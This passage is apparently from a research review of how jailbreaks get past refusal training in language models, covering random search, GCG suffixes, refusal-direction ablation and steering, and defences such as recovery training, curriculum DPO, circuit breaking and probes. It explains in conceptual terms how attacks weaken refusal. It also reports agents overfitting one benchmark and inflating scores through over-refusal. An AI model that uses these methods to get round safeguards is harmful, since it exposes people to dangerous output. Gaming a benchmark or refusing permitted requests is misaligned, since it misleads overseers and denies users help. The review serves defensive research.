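Successful suffixes thus tended to push against the refusal direction, as the geometric explanation requires. If refusal also had a threshold, success would depend on the final component along this direction, which equals the starting component minus the push. Success should then be more likely when the push is larger and less likely when the starting component is larger. The joint fits show this pattern in Qwen, Vicuna and Llama 3.2, but in Llama 2 the starting component had no clear effect.

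But the measures predict success only modestly. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction, the joint fits ranged from 0.07 for Vicuna to 0.28 for Qwen. Success therefore also depends heavily on something besides movement along one direction.

The sideways shift is hard to interpret because the measure gives its size but not its direction. It could include movement along other refusal directions, a weaker recognition of harm or a general disruption of the model's processing. It still counts against the simplest account, in which one direction controls refusal and all other movement is irrelevant.

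Correlations like these can't establish causes, so Ball and colleagues also intervened. They reworded each request ten times and checked whether versions closer to the refusal direction were harder to break. They were, but only weakly, with correlations of −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. The team then changed GCG's objective to also reward a larger push. On Llama 3.2, this raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but the rate fell below the original when the reward was too strong. Rewarding a sideways shift raised the rate from 1.5% (29 successes) to 2.7% (53 successes), though with so few successes, the increase could be partly luck. The refusal direction probably does affect whether attacks succeed, but its effect was small in these tests.

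GCG's suffixes are also not random. Its search for a compliant opening may favour strings that push against refusal, so scrambled letters might work differently. Biroli's probe is closer to random search because Biroli trained it on random noise, but it detects whatever predicts success, not necessarily the refusal direction.

### Lowered perception of harm

Jailbreaks may succeed by weakening the model's representation of a request as harmful. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery examined this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), using 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. To find a direction for harm, they had ChatGPT rewrite each request as a harmless one with mostly the same words, then averaged the difference between the vectors for the harmful and harmless versions. This controls for wording better than comparing unrelated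 harmful and harmless prompts.

In most of the models, successful jailbreaks clearly reduced the similarity between the request's vector and the harm direction, though the effect was much weaker in MPT 7B. But the size of the reduction did not match how often a jailbreak succeeded. Two types of jailbreak that hid the request among unrelated writing tasks reduced the similarity the most, but succeeded on 79% and 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. A role-play jailbreak reduced the similarity much less in Qwen1.5 14B and succeeded on 97% of requests.

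It is also unclear whether the direction represents harm or refusal, since adding either a harm direction or a refusal direction makes models refuse harmless questions. The team took its measurements at the end of the instruction, where a signal to refuse may already be present. When they averaged over all the instruction's tokens instead, the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT. Some of what looks like a drop in perceived harm may therefore be a weaker signal to refuse.

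The same experiments give better evidence that different jailbreaks have something in common. For each type of jailbreak, the team averaged the change it made to the vectors of harmful requests, then subtracted this average vector while the model processed successful jailbreaks of all types. At most 14% of the jailbreaks still worked on average, whichever type the vector came from. Even vectors from GCG's meaningless suffixes stopped jailbreaks written in plain English. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working.

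We would expect this result if many jailbreaks worked by weakening the same signal, but a strong enough push towards refusal might also stop a jailbreak however it works. The reverse experiment helps a little, because adding the vectors to plain harmful requests produced harmful answers far more often than adding a random vector did. The vectors therefore capture at least part of what makes jailbreaks work.

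Weakening the refusal signal may still not be enough to get a harmful answer. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) found that suffixes designed to suppress the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B removed most refusal phrases but rarely produced answers that classifiers labeled harmful. Ablating the direction produced such answers for more than half the requests. Ablation continues at every step while the model writes its answer, whereas a suffix can influence those later steps only indirectly and may also confuse the model about what to write.

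### How refusal changes with wording

Random search depends on how much refusal varies among slightly different versions of a request. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied this with about 10,000 harmless prompts, consisting of 2,000 originals and their paraphrases. For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it answered. They scored how much the refused prompt differed from those five in token representations, token probabilities and the overall predictability of the text. They call a refusal confused if the score passes a threshold.

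Models that refused equally often could differ widely on this measure. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals counted as confused, compared with only 0.4% of Qwen's. Llama 2 7B refused 59% of the prompts, and about half of those refusals counted as confused. A model's overall refusal rate is therefore a poor predictor of how its refusals change from one wording to the next.

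However, the score does not measure how often a paraphrase changes the outcome. It rises when the answered neighbours differ more from the refused prompt, so a high score could also mean that the refused prompt had no close neighbours. Anonto and colleagues also suggest that refusals near risky wording are more consistent. In Mistral, 28% of refusals of risky-sounding paraphrases were confused, compared with about 60% in some safer groups. But the rate was 27% for safe-sounding paraphrases that shared equally few words with the original, so the difference may come from word overlap rather than risk. The 28% and 27% figures are based on only about 18 and 11 refusals. Since all the prompts were harmless, the study doesn't show how stable refusals of harmful requests are.

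A yes-or-no record of refusals also hides how close each prompt came to the boundary. A finer measure compares the scores of the first tokens that usually begin refusals with those that usually begin compliant answers. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) defines the gap as

G = log(sum of e^z over refusing openers) − log(sum of e^z over complying openers)

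where z is a token's logit. If these openers account for nearly all the probability, a model sampling at temperature 1 starts to comply with probability 1/(1 + e^G). That is 50% when G is 0, 4.7% when it is 3 and 0.14% when it is 6.6. A change of wording that lowers the gap from 6.6 to 3 makes a compliant opening about 35 times as likely, even though the model would still refuse on nearly every try.

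A score of this kind guides random local search and is also useful to researchers. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses a similar score for models that process images and text, and finds shifts in their tendency to refuse that a simple refusal rate does not show.

How well the first token represents the whole answer depends on the model. In the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 refusals examined began with "I'm", and none of 180 compliant answers began with "I". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scores refusal by the probability of one stock phrase. This score was less reliable for Llama 3.2 3B, where the phrase covered about 88% of refusals. Given one prompt the model refused and one it answered, the score ranked them correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

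### What meaning contributes

Most searches start from a readable request and change or add to it. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) left out the request. They used random local search to find meaningless strings that made a model begin a specified harmful answer, without a template or any mention of the subject in the prompt.

The search succeeded for 52% of 50 targets on Gemma 7B, 62% on Llama 2 7B, 64% on Qwen2.5 7B and 90% on Mistral 7B. Successful runs needed about 18,000 to 49,000 evaluations on average, depending on the model, and individual runs varied widely. In earlier experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a similar search that kept the request and added a handwritten template succeeded 100% of the time with far fewer evaluations. Meaningful text evidently makes the search much shorter.

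The success rates may be somewhat too high. Rando and Vaiter had a judge model score the answers from every stage of a search and kept the best, so each run gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. Meaning also played some part, because the search aimed for a specified opening that names the harmful subject. Once the model has written that opening, its own text supplies the context that the prompt lacks.

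The result complicates the threshold model. A readable request specifies what to write about, but also gives the model something to refuse. A meaningless string may not trigger refusal at all. If it doesn't, most of the search goes toward getting the model to the right subject, so the amount of searching needed is a poor measure of the strength of refusal. Still, the result suggests that a model can write harmful text without first reading a harmful request and overcoming its refusal.

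Rando and Vaiter also found that replacing a single token in a good string usually changed its score only slightly, so the search could improve in small steps. They plotted only the best of the few replacements tried at each step, which makes the score appear to change more smoothly than it does. Still, the probability of a harmful opening seems to change fairly gradually, even where the final answer switches abruptly between refusal and compliance.

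### How the four explanations fare

The arithmetic of repeated tries is consistent with all of these findings because it applies whatever the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The findings can therefore only help us choose among the other three explanations, which concern what determines that probability.

The best evidence here for shallow training is the effect of the first token. Making Llama 3 8B start with a compliant word nearly eliminated its refusals, and the strings found by Rando and Vaiter often led to full harmful answers once the compliant opening was in place. The suffixes of Cakar and colleagues are harder to reconcile with shallow training, because they removed the usual refusal phrases without producing much harmful content. The suffixes may have garbled the answers, or Llama 2 may have declined in other words.

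If only a few directions control refusal, successful suffixes should push against the refusal direction and very different jailbreaks should share a component, and both are true. But this idea does not predict the importance of sideways movement. It also fits poorly with the model that had latent adversarial training, whose refusals survived the change of wording but were still easy to remove by steering. A few directions may be necessary for refusal without being what most prompts attack.

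The structural explanation receives the least support. A weakness common to all transformers would explain why meaningless strings work on four different models, but a gap in the training data would explain it just as well, because these models had broadly similar training that probably included few examples of meaningless text.

### An experiment that would separate them

The most useful experiment would be to train copies of one model with one, two or three independent refusal mechanisms, send each copy the same random variations of each request, and measure the per-attempt probability of success for each request. Researchers would need to check that the copies are equally capable and refuse harmless requests equally often, since a copy that refuses everything would also be hard to break.

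They should also check independence directly. In a copy with two mechanisms, A and B, they could ablate B and measure the success rate p_A with only A working, then ablate A and measure p_B. With both mechanisms intact, independence predicts

p = p_A × p_B

for each request. If both rates are 5%, the combined rate should be 0.25%. If the two refusal scores have a correlation of 0.9, it should be about 3.2%. This would link ablation to prompts within the same model, which none of the experiments so far has done. The rates have to be fairly high to begin with, because at 0.25% it takes about 10,000 tries to get 25 successes, and even then the estimate has a standard error of about 20%.

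A large drop in p would show that a lack of independent mechanisms is one reason random search takes little compute. If p barely changed even though ablating either mechanism alone left refusal intact, the random variations would probably be disrupting something both mechanisms depend on, such as the model's ability to recognize harm. Researchers could test this by asking the model whether the successful variations are harmful.

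Counting mechanisms would not show whether shallow training matters, because two mechanisms could both act only on the first token. To test whether it does, the researchers would need to train half the copies to return to refusing after a compliant opening. If this training lowered p regardless of how many mechanisms a copy had, depth itself would matter. The structural view makes the weaker prediction that p would stop falling at some level above zero, whatever the training. No finite number of tries could rule out such a floor, but it would not matter in practice if p were very low.

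Labunets has come closest to this experiment by training copies of one model on more and less varied refusal openings, but attacked them only with ablation. The copies trained on more varied openings had higher stable rank, which doesn't show that their refusal directions are independent, since refusals can spread over many directions and still all depend on one judgement that the request is harmful.

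## Which training changes make search more expensive

Developers can test the four explanations by changing how they train a model and measuring how much harder it becomes to find jailbreaks. If refusal fails because training shaped only the opening of an answer, training that also shapes later parts should help. If it fails because it depends on a few internal directions, a model that has learned to refuse without them should be harder to jailbreak. If the weakness is structural, it would limit the gains from all of these changes.

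Whether a training change deters attackers depends on how much it raises the cost of search. A Best-of-N search that succeeded on half the requests to GPT-4o cost $9. A fivefold increase would raise that to $45, which would deter almost nobody, while a thousandfold increase would raise it to $9,000. The dispute is whether training can raise the cost by orders of magnitude or only by a small factor.

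### A standard of proof

A drop in ASR at a fixed number of tries is a poor measure of how many more tries an attacker would need. With 10,000 variants per request, Best-of-N broke 52% of requests to a Llama model with circuit breaking and 94% to an ordinary one. Reaching 94% on the protected model would take about 4 times as many tries if every request had the same probability of success per attempt, because the number of tries needed for a success rate S would then be proportional to −log(1 − S). If the success rate instead followed the Best-of-N power law with an exponent of 0.4, it would take about 360 times as many.

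A convincing test of a defence measures the attack success rate at several values of N, the number of attempts the attacker makes. It includes attacks that the developers did not train against, since a model may learn to recognise only the style of a particular attack. It also measures over-refusal, because a model that declines every request would resist any search but have no use.

People also need to check a sample of the judge's decisions. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate harmful requests into languages with little training data. The average attack success rate was 96.0% when they judged responses only by refusal keywords and 2.7% when a language model judged them by written criteria. Changing the number and arrangement of tries also reversed the ranking of two other attacks.

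Even a good result may not last, since many published defences have failed once attackers adapted to them.

### Recovering from a bad start

Qi and colleagues tested the shallow view by training Llama 2 7B Chat to return to refusing after a harmful opening. Each example consisted of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They minimised

loss = 0.2 × (average of −log P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)) + 0.8 × (average of −log P(usual answer | harmless request))

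Half the time k was 0, which is the same as ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term kept the model close to its earlier answers on harmless instructions. The harmful part of the data had only 256 examples.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
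| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Supplied openings almost stopped working, as the shallow view predicts. Strings found by GCG, the gradient-guided search, remained more effective, possibly because they stay in the prompt and can influence every later token, including where the model would otherwise start to refuse.

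The results for varied sampling settings are the easiest to convert into the number of tries an attacker needs, because they come from repeated tries at an unchanged request. If all requests had the same p, an attacker would need about 7 times as many tries on the HEx-PHI requests after the training, and about 180 times as many on the MaliciousInstruct requests. The larger figure depends on very few successes, and p surely varies between requests. Still, the training seems to have a much larger effect on MaliciousInstruct, where it increases the number of tries by perhaps a factor of around 100.

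The training had little effect on general usefulness. Judges preferred Llama's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training, though this standard comparison doesn't measure over-refusal.

Later tests showed the limits of recovery training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave much longer harmful openings to a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on recovery examples. After 500 harmful tokens, the recovery-trained model refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set, while the ordinary model almost never refused. Fifty steps of training on harmless instructions cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%. Recovery training also did not help against the genetic attack AutoDAN, which succeeded 94% of the time on the recovery-trained model and 92% on the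 ordinary one.

### From easy examples to hard ones

A developer can also deepen refusal without writing any recovery examples. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept the usual preference-training method, DPO, and changed the order of the data. For each pair of a safe and an unsafe answer, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(0.1 × m)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The margin m measures how much more the model has come to favour the safe answer over the unsafe one, compared with a frozen reference model:

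m = log(P(safe)/P_ref(safe)) − log(P(unsafe)/P_ref(unsafe))

To rank the pairs by difficulty, the team had the untrained model answer each request and measured whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe or the unsafe one. A pair was easy if the model's answer was closer to the safe one. They sorted the pairs into three groups and trained on the easiest group first. Within each group, they started with the easiest pairs and gradually added harder ones. After each group, the newly trained model became the reference for the next group.

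Changing the reference matters because DPO's updates shrink as the model learns to prefer the chosen responses. The gradient from each pair is proportional to σ(−0.1 × m), where m is how much the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses has grown relative to the reference model. This factor is 0.5 when m is 0 and 0.018 when m is 40. Making the current model the new reference resets m to 0 and the factor to 0.5. However, an earlier method that updated the reference but shuffled the pairs within each group gave smaller gains, so the order of the pairs seems to help too.

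Kumar and colleagues started with versions of three models that other people had modified to remove refusal, so the models had to learn to refuse again. The table compares ordinary DPO with the curriculum on the same data.

| Model | 20 harmful tokens supplied | GCG strings | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% → 29.1% | 23.6% → 10.4% | 33.6% → 22.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 60.0% → 23.5% | 31.6% → 13.4% | 48.0% → 31.2% |
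| Yi 1.5 9B | 34.2% → 15.3% | 16.4% → 2.7% | 30.8% → 8.8% |

One of the five attacks was the random local search of Andriushchenko and colleagues. On Yi, the curriculum cut its success rate from 38.3% to 5.8%. This is a large drop for an attack that adapts to its target model, but the search tested only 1,280 strings for each of 40 requests, with no restarts, while Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 steps. Kumar and colleagues note that a larger search would probably succeed more often. The GCG attack did not adapt to the retrained models, because the team reused strings it had found on the original version of each model.

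The curriculum did affect later parts of the answer more than ordinary DPO. On unsafe answers from held-out data, the average drop in log probability for tokens between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. This made the tokens about 27 and 8,100 times less likely than before training. Yet a 20-token harmful opening still worked on 15% to 29% of requests. Making one set of unsafe answers very unlikely evidently leaves other harmful continuations available.

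The method had little effect on how the models handled harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the models refused at most about 1%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. The low over-refusal is surprising, since Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found that preference training made Llama 3.1 8B refuse 34.4% of a similar set. Their training data and starting model differed, so over-refusal may depend more on those than on preference training itself.

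Bad labels may also weaken refusal training. Kumar and colleagues checked two popular safety datasets with a judge model. They found that 82.2% of the preferred answers in one were unsafe, and 87.2% of the rejected answers in the other were safe. They kept only about 11,000 of nearly 93,000 pairs. Both methods in the table used the cleaned data, so the gains come from the curriculum alone.

### Repeating the model's first judgement

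Zhang and colleagues developed a defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Chat software marks the start of each answer with a few special tokens, and in refusal training nearly every refusal comes straight after them. When they inserted these tokens again in the middle of a harmful answer, the model often refused at that point.

In one version of the defence, the software regularly pauses, copies the conversation, inserts the tokens and lets the model write up to 20 more. If the model refuses, the software stops the answer there. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the answer. In the other version, a linear probe uses the model's internal vector at the inserted token to classify the answer as harmful or harmless.

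The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B with 500 harmful tokens already in place. The first column gives the range over four test sets.

| Defence | Stopped or refused | Harmless XSTest requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery examples | 47–61% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95–99% | 20.6% |
| Inserted tokens, model continues | 79–94% | 6.2% |
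| Inserted tokens, linear probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

In the last three rows, the final column counts only alarms raised by the added check, so the model's own refusals of harmless requests are additional.

This supports part of the shallow view. The model can still detect the harm hundreds of tokens into an answer, but nothing prompts it to act on it. This also suggests defending against random search by checking the answer as well as the prompt. The vectors for harmful and harmless conversations largely overlapped at the end of the prompt and separated as the answer grew longer. Scrambled spelling may disguise a request, but a useful answer has to be readable, so the answer provides clearer evidence of harm than the prompt.

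Against four prompt-based attacks, including GCG and AutoDAN, the probe cut the success rate on Gemma from over 50% to 2%. Those attacks are optimized to produce a harmful answer, not to evade the probe. If a model gave harmful answers on 1% of tries and the probe independently missed 2% of those, a random search would need 50 times as many tries. But if the probe tended to miss the same kinds of answer, an attacker who found one such kind would need few extra tries.

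The developer also has to control the software that runs the model, because anyone running their own copy of an open model can leave the check out. A few harmful tokens may reach the user before the check stops the answer.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data. In its general form, it looks for the weights that minimise

average over inputs x of (the largest loss that any permitted change to x can cause)

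Nobody can compute the largest loss over all possible texts, so developers run an attack for a limited time and train on what it finds. This tests whether jailbreaks exploit gaps in the training data. If they do, filling the gaps should protect against these attacks and similar ones.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence, from models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models were classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and ordinary email. An attack succeeds if added tokens make the classifier change a correct decision. This avoids the problem of unreliable judges, but refusing a request is a more complicated task than spotting spam.

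In each round of training, researchers attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained it on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Performance on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

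The protection carried over to some new attacks. Models trained against GCG also resisted a weaker attack that builds a string without gradients. Training against random strings of tokens gave much less protection against GCG, particularly in large models. The models had trained on strings at the end of the prompt. Larger ones also resisted strings inserted shortly before the end, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Best-of-N scrambles the letters of the request itself, so training on appended strings might not help much against it.

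Howe and colleagues also asked how much more an attacker must spend when a developer spends more on adversarial training. For a fixed ASR of 2%, their results roughly follow

attack compute ∝ (training compute)^s

with s below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer would have to spend 100 times as much to make the attack 10 times as expensive. The cost of search can therefore rise by orders of magnitude, but the developer's spending has to rise faster. The comparison is less one-sided than it sounds, since the developer pays once and the attacker pays for every input. Larger models also started from a better position, and if that trend continued, attacking them would eventually cost more than defending them.

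Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. Among classifiers without safety training, larger models were much more robust on one task but less robust on another. Qwen2.5 chat models, which had already learned to refuse, became steadily harder to break with size.

### Attacking the vectors inside the model

Finding attack prompts for training is slow, so some researchers attack the model's internal vectors instead. In latent adversarial training, each step begins with a harmful request and a search, guided by gradients, for a small change δ to the residual stream that makes the model comply. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite δ:

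loss = (largest value of −log P(refusal | request, x + δ) over all δ no longer than ε) + (ordinary loss on harmless requests)

Here x is the residual-stream vector and ε limits the size of the change. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) is an early example. Every jailbreak prompt has to work through these vectors, so a model that refused under every change shorter than ε would resist any prompt whose effect stayed within that distance, whatever its wording. But the training can only approximate the worst change, and real prompt edits may move the vectors further than ε.

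According to *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), another weakness is that the changes found in training lead to a narrow range of harmful behaviour, while real jailbreaks produce many kinds. The paper proposes drawing varied harmful answers from plain requests, without choosing a target answer in advance.

Mishra and colleagues found that a Llama 3 8B model with latent adversarial training resisted a change of wording but not steering. They did not search over prompts, so the result doesn't show how many tries an attacker would need against a model trained this way.

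*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes a method that takes less compute because it removes the refusal direction during training instead of searching for δ. The developer computes the direction r from harmful and harmless requests, deletes the component along r while the model processes a harmful request, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The model also trains on normal answers to harmless requests, with nothing deleted. If refusal depends on one direction, this should force the model to develop another way to refuse.

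Deleting the component along r may imitate a jailbreak imperfectly. In Llama 3 8B, this component is not close to zero for harmless requests, so setting it to zero can put the model in a state that neither harmful nor harmless requests would normally produce. The component is closer to zero in Gemma 2B. The paper reports that trained models refused at most 0.1% of MMLU questions, but this is an easy test of over-refusal because few exam questions sound dangerous.

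*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) combines this approach with harmful openings, so it addresses both the shallow view and the dependence on few directions. It removes the refusal direction at random during training. Llama 3 8B learned too little when removal was too rare, and refused too many harmless requests when it was too frequent. A single fixed direction gave a better balance than recomputing the direction during training or using a different one for each layer.

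Training may have moved a model's refusal direction, so an attack used to test the model should recompute it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) does this and also tries directions taken from other versions of the model. Labunets found that varied refusal openings also make refusal harder to remove by ablation. Neither kind of test shows how well the model would resist a search over prompts.

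Circuit breaking targets the states that produce harmful text, whether or not the model began by refusing. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its vectors h_old with the vectors h_new of the model in training:

loss = a × (average of max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful answers) + b × (average distance between h_new and h_old on harmless text)

The first term pushes the vectors for harmful text until they are at right angles to their original directions, so the model can no longer continue such text properly. The second term keeps the vectors for harmless text close to where they were. During training, the weights a and b shift emphasis from the first term to the second.

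This ought to be a good defence against random search, because it does not rely on recognising a scrambled request. Best-of-N still often succeeded against the protected Llama model, so some harmful answers must have passed through states that the training had not disrupted.

### Reasoning before answering

Developers can also train a model to write an assessment of each request before it replies. They first fine-tune it on examples that work through what the user wants and whether helping would cause harm. They may then use reinforcement learning to reward assessments that lead to the right decision. This training tests whether jailbreaks work by hiding the harm in a request. A model that first restates a scrambled request in plain words might recognise the harm more easily.

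The evidence on whether reasoning before answering improves robustness is mixed. Howe and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that giving a model more computation when it answers can reliably improve robustness. Yong and Bach's examples of safety reasoning restored refusals in a reasoning model, but they tested only plain requests. The model still sometimes invented excuses for helping, so reasoning gives an attacker using search another stage to exploit.

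The experiments on Gemma 2 tested a simpler form of reflection, which was to ask the model whether its answer so far was harmful. This check caught nearly all the long harmful openings, but it also flagged 20.6% of the harmless XSTest requests. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked poorly on models that reason at length.

Random search takes more tries if the assessment and the final decision fail independently. If scrambling a request makes the assessment wrong on one try in 100, and a wrong assessment always leads to a harmful answer, the search needs about 100 tries, however long the reasoning is. If the model still refused 99% of the time after a wrong assessment, the search would need about 10,000 tries.

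### Automated researchers

Finding a good combination of these methods takes many experiments, which AI agents can now run. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to improve small open models, using Phi-4-mini for jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the model. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

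The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of scores on benchmarks that used appended strings, role-play and rewordings. If a method failed to improve on even one benchmark, its overall score was zero. Most of the jailbreak methods combined further safety training with changes to the refusal direction, and the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference training when preference training began to work better.

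After 152 attempts, the agents' best method had closed 67% of the gap, according to Anthropic (2026). The best of seven ideas from experienced human researchers closed 10%, although the researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas. The agents' method also improved results on a benchmark they had not seen and on a model 1.8 times as large.

Closing 67% of the gap leaves about a third of the failures. If every request's p fell by the same proportion, a random search would need only about three times as many tries. The true factor could be much larger for some requests and close to 1 for others. The experiment doesn't show how the factor varies, because it tested the trained model with prepared jailbreaks and short automated conversations, not a long search.

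A further experiment shows why defences need to be tested on unseen attacks. Three teams of agents each tried to improve results on a single jailbreak benchmark, and the agents mostly learned to pass only that test. The typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark. On the other benchmarks, the winning methods' average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

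Over-refusal was the easiest way to raise a score. On HarmBench, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In extreme cases, the model answered only 6% of the harmless requests. In a separate experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions failed because they refused too much. If a published defence was not checked for over-refusal, much of its apparent success may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

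The methods that passed still had drawbacks. The best jailbreak method lowered the model's score for following precise instructions by around 10 points, but the capability check could detect only larger drops.

### Measuring the cost directly

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures robustness by the computation an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. This measure can show differences that don't appear in success rates alone. In the open Tülu 3 models, GCG succeeded about as often after DPO as after the reinforcement learning that followed, but it needed noticeably more computation to break half the requests after reinforcement learning. The earliest version, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, was the most robust. Neither GCG nor PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites its prompts, broke half the requests to that version within the budget. Later stages of training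 can therefore reduce the computation that search needs, as DPO also seems to have done in OLMo 3.

A larger model can take more computation to break even when the attack needs fewer tries. GCG used 19.8 times as much computation on the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on the one with 0.5 billion, and a set of handwritten jailbreaks used 2.7 times as much. But each try on the larger model takes roughly 14 times as much computation, because it has 14 times as many parameters. GCG therefore needed only about 1.4 times as many tries, and the handwritten jailbreaks needed about a fifth as many. An attacker who pays for their own computers would find the larger model more expensive to break, though one who counts messages to a commercial service might find it easier.

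None of these 2026 studies meets the full standard of proof for a training change. Kumar and colleagues come closest, with five attacks, three separate training runs and a measure of over-refusal. They also compared their judge with human labels on 200 answers and found 93% agreement. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had missed a harmful answer. But the human labels covered answers to plain requests, not to jailbreaks, and they report results at only one budget per attack.

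The 2024 Best-of-N test of circuit breaking is stronger in some ways. It allowed up to 10,000 tries, used an attack unlike ordinary training data, and had people review the flagged answers. However, it did not measure whether circuit breaking made responses to harmless requests worse.

The published results are consistent with anything from a threefold to a several-hundredfold increase in the number of tries random search needs, depending mostly on how p varies between requests. In Biroli's barrier model, a thousandfold increase requires raising every request's barrier. Researchers can't tell from an average success rate whether training has done that. They would have to make thousands of attempts on each request before and after training, and compare how many it took to get the first confirmed harmful answer.
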